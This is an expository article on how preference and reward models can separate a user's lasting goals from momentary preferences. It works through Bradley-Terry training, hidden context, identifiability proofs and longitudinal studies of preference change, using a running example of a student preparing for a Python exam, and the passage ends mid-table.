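# Telling a User's Lasting Goals from Momentary Preferences in Preference and Reward Models

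## Lasting goals, momentary preferences and reward models

A preference model predicts which of several options a person would choose. Companies that build AI assistants rely on one kind, the reward model, which they train on human judgments to score replies. They then use the scores to train or steer the assistant. People who talk to an assistant reveal both lasting goals, which they pursue across many exchanges, such as passing an exam, and momentary preferences, which last for one exchange or a short stretch. The two are usually compatible, but when they conflict, a model trained only on people's immediate choices can give its highest score to a reply that makes the person's goal harder to reach.

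Developers have begun to write the distinction into their published guidance. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), which Anthropic uses in training its Claude models, lists a user's immediate desires separately from the final goals behind them. For example, someone who asks for one bug fix probably wants the whole program to work. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, states that models should understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection covers how a model should use conversations and memories to interpret what people intend and prefer. This guidance describes what a model should do, but whether a trained model can do it depends a good deal on its training data.

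### One conversation and four properties

A user tells an assistant that she has a Python exam in three weeks and asks for hints instead of solutions on her practice exercises. Six turns later she writes "just give me the code, I'm tired". Then she asks the assistant to reply in Spanish from now on.

A turn is one user message with its reply, and a session is one conversation, so all of this happens in a single session. According to *Long-term Measurements* (2026), a single session often has one definite goal, but the tasks change over several sessions, and a person's higher-level goals can change over months. Preparing for the exam falls awkwardly between those timescales because it spans many sessions and then ends on a known date.

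The word "stable" covers four properties of a preference that can vary separately: how long it lasts, whether it depends on context, whether the user endorses it, and whether it is an end or a means. It would be natural to call the exam and the Spanish "stable" and the request for code "unstable", but those labels don't specify which property is meant.

The wishes differ most plainly in how long they last. The wish to pass lasts three weeks, the wish for Spanish has no end date, and the wish for finished code may be gone by the next exercise. We can't tell from her wording whether she wants finished code for this exercise, for tonight, or for every exercise until the exam.

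A preference that depends on context can still last a long time, though people often treat the two as opposites. Suppose the student studies after work and asks for finished code every evening at about ten. Each request looks like a lapse, but she has a situational preference, one that returns with its context, in this case whenever she is tired, and it may do so for years. *EpiPersona* (2026), a method for modelling individual users, merges context dependence with short duration. Its prompt sorts preferences into "stable" ones, which are long-term traits such as values and social role, and "dynamic" ones, which depend on context and include style and tone. The student's request for Spanish would presumably count as dynamic because it concerns style, although she asked for it from now on. Her exam hardly fits the scheme, because the only entry for goals covers the immediate purpose of the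 current exchange.

A user endorses a preference if, on reflection, she wants it to guide what the assistant does. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes a case very close to the student's, in which a learner keeps asking for direct answers. A system that personalises from her behaviour learns to supply them, while one that aims to help her learn might offer graded hints. The learner may or may not endorse the pattern in her own requests. Askell and colleagues accept reliance on an assistant where the person would endorse it on reflection, such as someone who wants a piece of code and has no wish to learn how to write it. Their judgment changes if the person has expressed a desire to improve. The student has more or less done so by asking for hints. Even that doesn't quite decide the case at turn seven, because a tired person can have good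 reasons to stop, and she might think the next morning that taking the code and going to bed was right.

Finally, a user may want something for its own sake or as a means to something else. The student wants hints as a means to passing the exam. If a teacher convinced her that worked solutions would prepare her better, she could give up the hints and still want to pass. Passing is the end in this conversation, but it may itself be a means to changing jobs. The distinction matters for inference because a user who gives up a means may still want the end it served.

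| Preference | How long it lasts | Depends on context? | Does she endorse it? | End or means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the Python exam | Three weeks | No | Yes | End |
| Hints instead of solutions | Until the exam | Yes, only for practice exercises | Yes | Means |
| "Just give me the code" | Perhaps one turn | Yes, when tired | Unclear | Means |
| Replies in Spanish | Open-ended | No | Yes | Either |
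| A joke before the next exercise | One turn | No | Yes | End |
| Asking for the answer whenever an exercise takes over ten minutes | Years | Yes, when stuck | No, she regrets the habit | Means |

The table includes the joke because "momentary" is easily mistaken for "less important". An assistant that answered every passing wish with a reminder about the exam would be insufferable. The regretted habit is the opposite case, because a measure of stability that counted only how often a behaviour recurs might well rate it as the most stable thing about her.

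The scope of an instruction or preference is the set of turns, tasks or situations to which it applies. "From now on" gives the request for Spanish a start and no end, but leaves open whether the request covers comments inside the code, or practice questions for an exam that may be in English. The scope of the request for code is harder to determine. If it covers only one exercise, the request for hints applies again at the next. If it covers everything until the exam, the request for hints is now a superseded preference, meaning one that the user stated and later replaced.

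Misjudging the scope of a preference can do harm even when the preference is real and the user endorses it. *The Memory Trap* (Lampinen, 2026) describes agents with persistent memory whose users ask them to skip confirmation during low-stakes coding chores. The agents then skip it on simulated high-stakes tasks as well, though the users wanted it skipped only for the chores.

Existing classifications mostly don't separate lasting goals from momentary preferences. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) sorts preferences by whether the user states them or a system infers them, and by whether they concern how the user communicates and reasons or what the user prioritises in a given context. All three of the student's requests are explicit, so the first distinction does not separate them. Kelley and Riedl (2026) come closer in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent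 Effects on Epistemic Independence*, with a benchmark of 250 scenarios in which an immediate preference obstructs a long-term goal. In one, the user likes extreme workout challenges but needs to build up gradually and avoid injury. A language model wrote out each scenario with the user's genuine objective, the conflicting preference and the motives for promoting either one. This is a sensible way to test an assistant's advice, but it specifies which of the two wants is the genuine objective, which a real conversation leaves open.

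### Training a reward model on comparisons

A reward model is trained on comparisons in which a person, or sometimes another AI model, reads two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. At turn seven, the pair might be a complete function and a hint about where the student's loop goes wrong, and she picks the function. The training data store this comparison as a prompt $x$, a chosen reply $y^+$ and a rejected reply $y^-$. In a conversation, the prompt can include all the earlier turns.

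To get from choices to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. In its original form every item has a positive strength $p$, and the chance that a judge prefers item $i$ to item $j$ is $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of his course on reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewrites each strength as $e^{r}$, so that the score $r$ can be any real number, which is what a neural network naturally outputs. For two replies this gives

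$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y^+)}}{e^{r(x,y^+)}+e^{r(x,y^-)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

When two replies have equal scores, the judge is equally likely to prefer either. A lead of one point means the judge prefers the higher-scoring reply about 73% of the time, and a lead of three points about 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats a reward model as a proxy that developers should check against held-out comparisons and the downstream behaviour it produces, and does not read a raw score as an absolute amount of value.

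Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice it minimises the average, over all pairs, of

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big).$$

If the network scores the chosen reply one point above the rejected one, the loss on that pair is about 0.31. If it scores the chosen reply one point below, the loss is about 1.31 and the correction is larger. After training the reward model, developers can use reinforcement learning to train the assistant to produce high-scoring replies, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. They can also leave the assistant unchanged, sample several replies and keep the one with the highest score. In the standard set-up, each score applies to a single reply.

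Suppose the student faces the same pair a hundred times over the three weeks and picks the code seventy times. If nothing in the prompts distinguishes one occasion from another, the best fit sets $\sigma$ of the score difference to 0.7, so the code scores $\ln(70/30)$, or about 0.85, points higher than the hint. Training on that score pushes the assistant toward code every time, including the thirty times she wanted the hint.

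*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) describes the same averaging between people. When one user prefers a formal reply and another a casual one, a shared reward model scores the two replies about equally and satisfies neither user. The paper builds on methods that give each user separate weights on a common set of scoring functions. Those weights can tell two users apart, but not the student in the morning from the student at ten at night, because they are the same user.

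### What a label records and what it omits

A preference label records which reply won, but often not by how much. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, describes annotators grading pairs on a five-point scale that allows ties or an eight-point scale that forces a direction, after which nearly everyone reduces the grades to "chosen" and "rejected" for the Bradley-Terry loss. For Llama 2, Meta used the strength of preference by adding a term to the loss that called for a larger score gap when a reply was strongly preferred, but it dropped the term for Llama 3.

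The label also doesn't record when the person gave it, in what state or for what purpose. The prompt may contain some of this information. The student typed "I'm tired", so a reward model could in principle learn that people who write this prefer finished code. If she had typed only "just give me the code", the data would not have shown that she was tired.

Preference labels can just as easily leave out the user's purpose. *DRACULA* (2026), a study of the actions that users want AI research agents to take, describes a user who first wanted a report to open with short definitions of fall detection because these suited the audience. The same user later rejected this option because they already knew what a fall is. The choice depended on whether the user meant to share the report or read it themselves. Labels that recorded only the two choices would make the user seem inconsistent.

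Much preference data comes from paid annotators rather than from the users themselves. Lambert lists two open questions about this: whether judgments made at work carry over to end users, and whether annotators follow their instructions or their own values. An annotator who reads the student's conversation doesn't have an exam in three weeks and may not be tired, so their pick is either a guess at what she should get or a view of which reply is better written.

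The mathematics also leaves things out. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four assumptions of the Bradley-Terry model: preferences are transitive (anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C), a single number captures them, only the difference between scores matters, and each comparison is independent of the others. Independence is doubtful even within one sitting, because people's preferences can shift while they label many examples in a row, as Lambert points out in *The Nature of Preferences*. The single number is the more serious restriction here, because "helps her pass" and "lets her stop for tonight" are different merits, and one score has to trade them off at some fixed rate for any given prompt.

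Developers could add the hour, the task and the user's stated purpose to $x$ without changing the formula. Endorsement is harder to add because the user makes that judgment later, if at all.

### Three fields that met the problem earlier

Recommender systems, dialogue systems and economics all ran into this problem before reward models did. Designers of recommender systems had huge logs of clicks and purchases that showed when people acted but rarely why, so they had to guess from the pattern which interests would last. They still have to guess. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) notes that a burst of activity may reflect a short-term need, curiosity about an event or the start of a long-term interest. A dialogue system that books restaurant tables gets the request in words, but it has to act while the user is still changing the date and the number of guests. Its designers therefore had it keep a running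 estimate of the goal, called a belief state, and update it from turn to turn. *OnGoal* (2025) describes such tracking as typically a choice among predefined goals, but open-ended conversation has no predefined list. Economists distinguish stated preference, what people say they want, from revealed preference, what their choices imply. A theory that infers what people want from their choices can't easily account for someone who plans one thing and picks another. Among the critics Lambert cites, Amartya Sen argued in 1973 that choice and preference are different things, and Albert Hirschman argued in 1984 that people have preferences about their own preferences, as the student does at turn seven if she wants the code but wishes she didn't.

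## Why choices in one conversation cannot settle which is which

Suppose the assistant shows the student a hint and a finished function. Call the hint's score minus the function's score $s_t$, and split it in two:

$$s_t = g + m_t$$

Here $g$ is the lasting part, which stays the same for the three weeks before the exam, and $m_t$ is the amount her state at turn $t$ adds or subtracts. Under the Bradley-Terry model, she picks the hint with probability $\sigma(g+m_t)$. If her state doesn't change during a session, $m_t$ is a constant $m$, and the two parts affect her choices only through their sum. Raising $g$ by any amount and lowering $m$ by the same amount leaves every predicted probability unchanged. With a thousand more comparisons that evening, we could estimate the sum very precisely but still couldn't tell how much of it is $g$ and how much is $m$.

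If the student has a lasting preference of +1.0 for hints and tiredness subtracts 2.2, the sum is −1.2, so she picks hints 23% of the time. A classmate who is wide awake but has a lasting dislike of hints, with $g=-1.2$ and $m=0$, also picks them 23% of the time. No method could tell the two apart from that evening's choices alone.

One session in which the user is rested, with $m$ at zero, can tell the two users apart. She picks hints 73% of the time in that state, and he still picks them 23% of the time, so a single choice is weak evidence. One hint only triples the odds that the user is her. If seven of ten choices are hints, those odds rise by a factor of about 130.

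The rested session shows that her score moves 2.2 points between the two states, but it doesn't establish that the rested state is the neutral one. We could instead say that she dislikes hints by 1.2 and that a good night's sleep raises her score by 2.2, and we would predict every choice equally well. Most people would take the rested score as her lasting preference, partly because it agrees with what she asked for at the start. That is a judgment about which state should count, and it has to be based on something other than her choices.

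Suppose that nobody records whether she is tired, and that she is tired in 80% of her sessions. She picks hints in 0.8 × 23% + 0.2 × 73%, or about 33%, of all comparisons. A single score fitted to the pooled data is ln(0.33/0.67), or about −0.7, while the lasting part is +1.0. The fitted score has the wrong sign for her goal, and more data of the same kind would only make the developers more confident in it. With these numbers, the sign flips once she is tired in more than 46% of sessions. The threshold is below half because she prefers code when tired slightly more strongly than she prefers hints when rested.

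### Hidden context and the Borda count

The student's unrecorded tiredness is hidden context, the term *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses for anything that affects people's judgments but is not an input to the reward model. The day of the week, the annotator's identity, the annotator's instructions, or a lapse of attention can also be hidden context.

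Their main theorem is that ordinary Bradley-Terry training in that situation ranks replies by their Borda count, a voting rule. A reply's Borda count here is its chance of beating another reply, averaged over all the other replies and all the hidden contexts. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model flexible enough to give every reply any score.

A made-up case with four replies shows how the rule works. The student is tired in 55% of sessions, and whether or not she is tired, she always picks the reply she ranks higher at the time.

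| Reply | Rank when tired (55%) | Rank when rested (45%) | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished code | 1 | 4 | 55% |
| Code with explanations | 2 | 2 | 67% |
| Hint | 3 | 1 | 63% |
| Lecture on the theory | 4 | 3 | 15% |

Finished code would beat each of the other replies 55 to 45 in a direct comparison, yet the explained code gets the highest score. Removing the lecture from the pool moves finished code to the top, although the student doesn't rank the lecture first in either state. So the scores depend on which other replies the developers happened to sample. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that the Borda count tends to favour compromise replies that no group strongly objects to and to push down polarising ones. For a single user, the "groups" are her own states, and a compromise between them may not be the right reply in either state.

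Siththaranjan and colleagues also compare this ranking with the ranking by average utility, which is how much people would value each reply on average across the hidden contexts. The two agree if hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every reply. Tiredness doesn't meet this condition, because it makes hints less useful but doesn't affect the value of code. The paper proves that no deterministic algorithm can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons that omit the context, even with unlimited data. The proof assumes that people always choose the reply with the higher utility at that moment, so the data show which reply they preferred but not how strongly.

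Average utility is the wrong target for finding a lasting goal. The student's average utility for hints is 0.8 × (−1.2) + 0.2 × 1.0 = −0.76. Even a perfect estimate of this average would be negative, although hints have positive value for her lasting goal.

Developers can at least check for hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models that give each reply a spread of possible scores instead of a single one, and measured how much of the total variation in scores the replies' text explained. With one version of the method, the share was 0.89 on data that annotators had labelled for helpfulness and 0.77 on data labelled for harmlessness. It fell to 0.53 when the researchers mixed the two sets without marking which was which. A low share is a reason to look for a missing variable, but that variable could be a mood, a different annotator or a different set of instructions.

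### Separating preferences from irrationality

Missing information is only part of the problem, so developers cannot solve it just by recording more. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who already knows a person's entire policy $\pi$, meaning what she does in every possible state, tired or rested. In their set-up, the policy comes from a hidden reward function $R$, which contains what she wants, and a hidden planner $p$, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all her biases and lapses. The observer has to infer both $R$ and $p$ from $\pi$, knowing only that $\pi=p(R)$.

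They prove that any reward function fits any policy, given a suitable planner. The proof takes one line: one possible planner ignores the reward function and always produces the observed policy. The student takes hints when rested and code when tired, and several explanations fit this behavior perfectly. She may want to learn but give in when she is tired. She may want exactly what she picks at each moment and never make a mistake. She may want nothing and act from habit. Or she may want the reverse of everything she picks and fail every time.

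Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simple explanations does not rule out the sillier readings. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Once a program contains the student's policy, a short extra instruction turns it into "she wants whatever she does", so that reading is close to the simplest possible. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward also takes only a short instruction, so "she wants to learn and gives in at night" is about as simple as its exact opposite. These proofs assume a programming language in which such operations are short, as they are in any ordinary one. They also argue, without a proof, that the readings people find sensible are more complex than degenerate ones like "she wants whatever she does", because a sensible reading has to specify how strong each bias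 is in each situation.

People still infer preferences every day and often agree with one another. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", not learned from observation, about which wants are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. One example is the judgment that the student's rested state is the one that counts.

### What can break the tie

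A longer record of the same kind can't replace such an assumption, and *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof. If two possible users would leave the same record but want different actions, any procedure that uses only the record behaves the same way for both. Its chances of being right in the two cases add up to at most one, so it fails at least half the time for at least one of the users. A reliable statement from the user, an intervention that changes the situation, or a justified restriction on which users are possible can help.

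Variation in context helps if it changes the momentary preference but not the lasting goal. Economists call this condition an exclusion restriction, and it is easy to get wrong. If the student's rested sessions fall at weekends, when she also picks easier exercises, her apparent liking for hints may come from the exercises. Even when the condition holds, several answers can fit the same choices. Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, proved that a change in a person's future payoffs but not the current ones narrows the weight they put on the future to a finite set of values, but not always to one. Moving the student's exam date might be such a change. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, added present bias, an extra preference for immediate payoffs.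 They found that choices usually identify both the present bias and the weight on the future in principle, but in practice give a good estimate only of their product.

Asking the same person more than once can show whether a split in the data reflects differences between people or inconsistency within each person. Suppose half of all labels favour hints. Half the users might always want hints and the other half never, or every user might choose at random with equal odds. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous one-off choices cannot distinguish these cases, but that asking each person twice can. If preferences are fixed, two different users disagree half the time, while a user asked twice always gives the same answer. If users choose at random, two users disagree half the time and a user asked twice changes their answer half the time. With choices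 coded as +1 and −1, the gap between these two rates equals half the variance in people's stable leanings.

That result holds only if a person's two answers are independent given her stable leaning, and a mood that lasts through both makes them dependent. Suppose a thousand copies of the student each have a lasting preference of +1.0, are tired in 80% of sessions, and answer twice within one session. The formula gives a persistent disagreement of 0.16, although their lasting preferences are identical. In the synthetic tests that Saravanan and colleagues ran, a value above 0.15 was grounds for personalising unless too many users had no clear preference. Asking each copy the second time on another day, when that copy may or may not be tired, would bring the figure down to about zero.

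Repeats can also recover the strength of a preference. Suppose a user slightly favours code in four sessions out of five, by 0.5 points, and strongly favours hints in the fifth, by 3 points. On average she favours hints by 0.2 points, yet she picks them in only 49% of comparisons. Aiyer and Shao (2026) show in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* that a modest number of repeats for each combination of user and task is enough to rank options by their average scores. This number grows with the logarithm of one over the gap between the options, so halving the gap adds a fixed number of repeats. But repeats are scarce. The January 2024 dataset from LM Arena, a site where visitors vote between two models' replies, held 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

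A user's statements can give direct evidence about $g$ or $m$. "I have an exam and I want hints" is evidence about $g$, and "I'm tired" is evidence about $m$. Asking for such statements is probably the easiest way to tell the two apart, but a user's momentary state may also affect what they say, and the scope of a statement can be as unclear as the scope of her request for code. People also state preferences that they would like to have but never act on. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* points out that behavioural signals such as ratings and conversation length can diverge from users' stated goals, and leaves open which should take priority.

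Data from other users supply the starting odds. The student and her classmate are equally likely to make the same choices on a tired evening, so by Bayes' rule those choices leave the odds unchanged. If 90% of earlier users with this pattern turned out to choose hints once rested, a system would assign a 90% probability to the student doing the same, however many tired evenings it observed. It would assign the same probability to her classmate and be wrong about him. The data must also show which labels came from the same person. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, with two or more types of user, nobody can learn the ranking by average reward without some information about who gave each label. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) notes that users cannot be sorted into groups when they are anonymous and may give only one comparison each.

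### Assuming how people decide

The remaining option is to assume how people get from wants to choices, then infer the wants from the choices. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for people who discount the future hyperbolically, which means dividing the value of anything $d$ steps away by $1+kd$. Under this rule, a preference can reverse as an option gets close. Suppose finished code gives the student relief worth 4 at once, working from a hint gives her satisfaction worth 6 an hour later, and $k$ is 1 per hour. At the moment of choice, the code is worth 4 and the hint is worth $6/2 = 3$, so she takes the code. Two hours earlier, the code was worth $4/3 \approx 1.3$ and the hint $6/4 = 1.5$, so she was planning to take the hint.

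Evans and colleagues distinguish naive agents, who expect to keep to their plans, from sophisticated ones, who foresee the reversal and try to avoid it. A naive student opens the exercise at ten at night and ends up taking the code, while a sophisticated one does her exercises before breakfast. The algorithm predicts what a person would do under many combinations of utilities, beliefs, discount rate, random error and agent type, then uses Bayes' rule to weigh each combination by how well it predicts what the person actually did.

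In one test, somebody walks through a small grid of streets to find lunch on three occasions. Twice they end up at a donut shop, and once they reach a vegetarian cafe by a longer route that avoids passing a donut shop. Someone who only counted the visits would conclude that they prefer donuts. An algorithm that allows for time inconsistency gives a probability of 0.59 that they prefer the cafe, because the detour makes sense for someone avoiding temptation. Without time inconsistency, the same kind of model infers a preference for donuts and has to treat the detour as random error. Of 50 people shown the three walks, 54% thought the walker preferred the cafe, with a margin of error of 7 points. That is close to an even split, so the match with human judgment is fairly weak support for the algorithm. Three walks also leave room for other explanations. In a variant where a noodle shop on the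 longer route is closed, the walker may have been heading there without knowing it was closed.

The assumed model can also mislead because it fixes in advance what counts as a mistake. Evans and colleagues treat the undiscounted utilities as what the person prefers, so a tired student who goes to bed for a good reason looks the same as one who gives in.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, prove that even an observer who knows a person's discounting rule and has unlimited data on their behaviour in an environment cannot, in general, work out which course of action would be best for them under a different rule. This includes the ordinary exponential rule, which never produces reversals. For example, the student's choice at ten o'clock depends only on her relief from the code, 4, minus her discounted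 satisfaction from the hint, 6/2, which is 1. A student who gets relief worth 1 from the code and no satisfaction from the hint would make the same choice. Without discounting, though, this second student is better off with the code, while the original student is better off with the hint. Choices made two hours ahead would distinguish them. Evans and colleagues could reach an answer partly because they considered only a narrow set of utilities, attached to a handful of restaurants.

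Beliefs cause a similar confusion. The student may pick hints because she enjoys puzzles, or because she thinks hints will get her through the exam. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, separate the two with a model based on what they call the bootstrapped return. A person compares two stretches of activity and scores each as

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_T).$$

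The sum adds the reward $r$ for each action $a_t$ taken in each state $s_t$ of the stretch. $V(s_T)$ is what the person expects to follow from the stretch's final state. $r$ represents her goals, and $V$ represents her beliefs, which may be mistaken. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives the probability that she picks one stretch over another, and training fits $r$ and $V$ at the same time.

The paper proves that the fitted $r$ matches the person's real long-run preferences under two axioms: some reward function describes those preferences, and she compares two stretches by comparing the futures she imagines following from them. She must also imagine that the effects of any one stretch eventually fade. In a simulation, two artificial judges both wanted a robot to reach the corner of a five-by-five grid, but one wrongly believed it could pass through walls. Although their choices differed,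 the method recovered the same reward function from both. Doing so with reasonable accuracy took a large number of comparisons for such a small grid, about 15,000 from each judge.

A learner that leaves out $V$ can mistake means for ends. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) considers people who choose by bootstrapped return and a learner that assumes they look only at the reward along the way. If the comparisons cover single steps, the learner recovers $V$ and takes it for $r$. Even a small mistake can be serious when the end is rare and the means is easy to repeat. Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 20, each round trip takes about a hundred steps, and the necessary step before the goal gives −1. If the learned reward for that step is +1 instead, a system maximising it will repeat the step forever and never reach the goal, even though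 the person's true reward is −1 each time. A tutor trained this way might keep giving hints long after the exam.

The bootstrapped return separates goals from beliefs, but not lasting goals from moods. It assumes that $r$ is fixed and depends on a state that the system can observe. If the state leaves out the student's tiredness, the missing 2.2 points end up in $r$ or $V$, and tiredness is again hidden context. Long-range goals are also harder to learn. Learning slowed markedly when Marklund and Van Roy scaled up the expected future relative to the immediate reward, and for a student with an exam in three weeks, nearly everything at stake lies in the future. They found a partial remedy in comparing options that end in the same state, which makes the two $V$ terms cancel. A developer could ask the student to compare two explanations that would leave her knowing the same things, and her choice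 would then reflect how she likes to be taught rather than what she expects to help in the exam.

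## How much people's preferences vary, and whether models notice

One group of researchers recently estimated that about three quarters of the variation in how people come across in writing occurs within the same person. Another group estimated that people's habits with an AI assistant hardly change in six months. Both groups observed the same people repeatedly, which isn't possible with a single conversation. Their results seem to conflict mostly because they measured different things over different intervals.

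### Traits, states and measurement error

Psychologists have a standard way to divide up repeated measurements. Latent state-trait theory, which Rolf Steyer and colleagues developed in the 1990s, treats each measurement of a person as the sum of a stable trait, a state that depends on the situation, and error. In the letters already used for the student, a measurement of user $u$ in context $c$ is

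$$y_{u,c} = g_u + m_{u,c} + \varepsilon_{u,c}$$

The new term, $\varepsilon$, covers whatever would differ if we could measure the same person in the same state again, such as a careless answer or a misread question. The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the total variance that comes from stable differences between people:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\text{Var}(g)}{\text{Var}(g)+\text{Var}(m)+\text{Var}(\varepsilon)}$$

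If traits contribute a variance of 1, states 2 and error 1, the ICC is 0.25. The other 75% of the variance is within persons. A third of that is error, but the ICC alone doesn't separate error from states. The ICC can also be low when people's preferences are stable. Nearly every student wants code that runs, so $\text{Var}(g)$ for that preference is close to zero, and small errors would make the ICC low even if nobody's preference ever changed.

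Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, applied this idea to Chameleon, their dataset of 5,001 Reddit posts by 1,667 people, with three posts per person from different forums. Two programs extracted psychological cues from each post, one by matching words against dictionaries and the other with the language model GPT-4o. GPT-4o then filled in standard questionnaires as if it had written the post, which gave every post 26 scores for personality, values, motivation and attitudes to risk. The average ICC was 0.26 with the first method and 0.28 with the second, so 72 to 74% of the variance in scores was between posts by the same person.

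That figure includes measurement error, because the researchers estimated state and error together. They argue that noise can't explain the result, since the ICC was almost the same on all 26 scales and with both methods, but they acknowledge that having only three posts per person inflates the between-person share. If users did not differ at all, their three-post averages would still vary by chance, with a variance one third as large as the variance among a single user's posts. Treating that chance variation as a real difference between people would give an ICC of (1/3)/(1/3 + 1), or 0.25. The reported ICCs run from 0.25 to 0.31, so this floor may well be why they are so uniform. Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, corrected for the bias in the same data and found that stable differences account for only about 1% of the variance in the five personality scores.

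The correction leaves about 99% of the variance within persons, but it doesn't separate state from error. Much of that variance may be error, because when the two methods scored the same trait in the same posts, their scores correlated at only 0.06 on average. If both measured the same thing with independent errors, at least one of them was more than 90% noise. Harry and colleagues reply that the methods agree on the shape of a post's whole profile, with an average correlation of 0.71. But their formula, as written, uses raw scores, so the methods would appear to agree if nearly every post scored higher on kindness than on gambling.

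Some of the variation is surely real. Both methods scored posts in a forum about suicide higher on neuroticism and lower on competence, and posts about personal finance higher on achievement. But nobody yet knows what percentage of the variation is due to state. It is safer to conclude that one Reddit post, scored this way, is a very poor guide to how its author will score in another forum.

### Asking the same people again

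Researchers can also ask people to rate their own preferences instead of guessing them from text. For *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) collected 83,024 ratings from 160 people in seven surveys over 13 weeks. Each survey covered 52 everyday preferences, from spicy food to planning ahead, on a seven-point scale. Participants also described something new they planned to do in the next two weeks, chose six preferences it might affect, and rated those six before and after.

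Complete ratings were available for 470 planned events that had taken place or were under way. After 17.5% of them (95% confidence interval 13.2 to 21.9%), between two and five of the six preferences had changed by at least three points. The rate rises to 69.6% with a threshold of one point and falls to 6.6% with a threshold of four.

Li and colleagues left out events that participants had delayed or cancelled, so there is no baseline for how often ratings jump when nothing happens, and the 17.5% doesn't isolate the effect of the events. If every rating independently had a 13% chance of moving three points for no reason, about 18% of events would pass the same test. An average of 2.2 ratings would then move in each qualifying event, compared with 2.6 in the survey. The shifts therefore cluster more than independent noise would, although a few careless participants could produce clusters too.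 The released data record which events were delayed or cancelled, so somebody could use those as the baseline.

Nearly all the participants were under 40, and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training. They don't represent the public well, but they may be a good sample of the people who label preference data.

Small shifts in how someone uses a scale can change their ratings, but a choice between two fixed options leaves less room for this. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. They described each patient by eight features, such as the years of life a transplant would add, the number of dependent children and any past violent crimes. They analysed 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six scenarios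 came back twice in every session, with the features and patients reordered so that people wouldn't recognise them.

On average, participants went against their own usual answer between 6 and 20% of the time, depending on the scenario. Flipping a coin would give a rate of about 34 to 38% over the six to ten times each scenario came up, so 20% is more than half the rate expected from guessing. Reversals were rarest when almost every feature favoured the same patient and more common when the features favoured different patients.

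It is hard to answer the title's question of whether this is change or noise, because a completely fixed preference could produce all of these reversals. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an option whose score is always 1.4 points higher still loses 20% of the time. Keswani and colleagues found better evidence of change by fitting a separate model to each of a person's sessions. The models agreed less when the sessions were further apart, though the relationship was weak (a rank correlation of −0.12).

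The researchers also split participants at the median on how consistently they answered repeated scenarios and on how well their session models agreed. The 147 people who were steady on both measures came to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. Developers should prefer these people's early answers if they were getting tired, but the later ones if they were working out what mattered to them. As with the student, choices alone don't show which explanation is right, and Keswani and colleagues conclude that developers also need people's reasons.

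Models trained on people's own choices had error rates 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people who were unsteady on both measures than for the steady group. Much of that gap is unavoidable, because no model can predict random choices. But in three out of four tests, the models' errors for the unsteady group also grew with the number of questions since training. Constant noise would not cause this, although increasing fatigue might.

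### Interests and habits over longer periods

Records of online activity cover more behaviour and require less effort from the people studied. *PersonaMem-v3* analyses 1,554 sustained interests in social-media histories. Users kept returning to 77% of them, 8% were emerging, 13% were fading, and 1% were short bursts. These figures probably make interests look steadier than they are. The analysis covers only sustained interests, which must exclude many short bursts. The "users" are also composites. The underlying dataset pools the histories of about ten people with similar interests and draws new histories from the pool, so one person's sudden enthusiasm can be hidden by the others' steady habits. The histories also last only 30 days, so the student's interest in Python might look as durable as any other and be gone a week later.

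Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) studied real individuals over a longer period, following 11,905 apparently new users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot for up to six months in 2024. They found that users' habits changed very little. The complexity of a user's messages rose by 6 to 10%, and the share of completed tasks by at most 2%. The differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large, and people who would become heavy users behaved differently from early on. However, the study measured average trends in fairly coarse features, so a student who asked for hints every morning and for finished code every night for six months would show no trend.

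| What the researchers measured | Time between measurements | Result |
|---|---|---|
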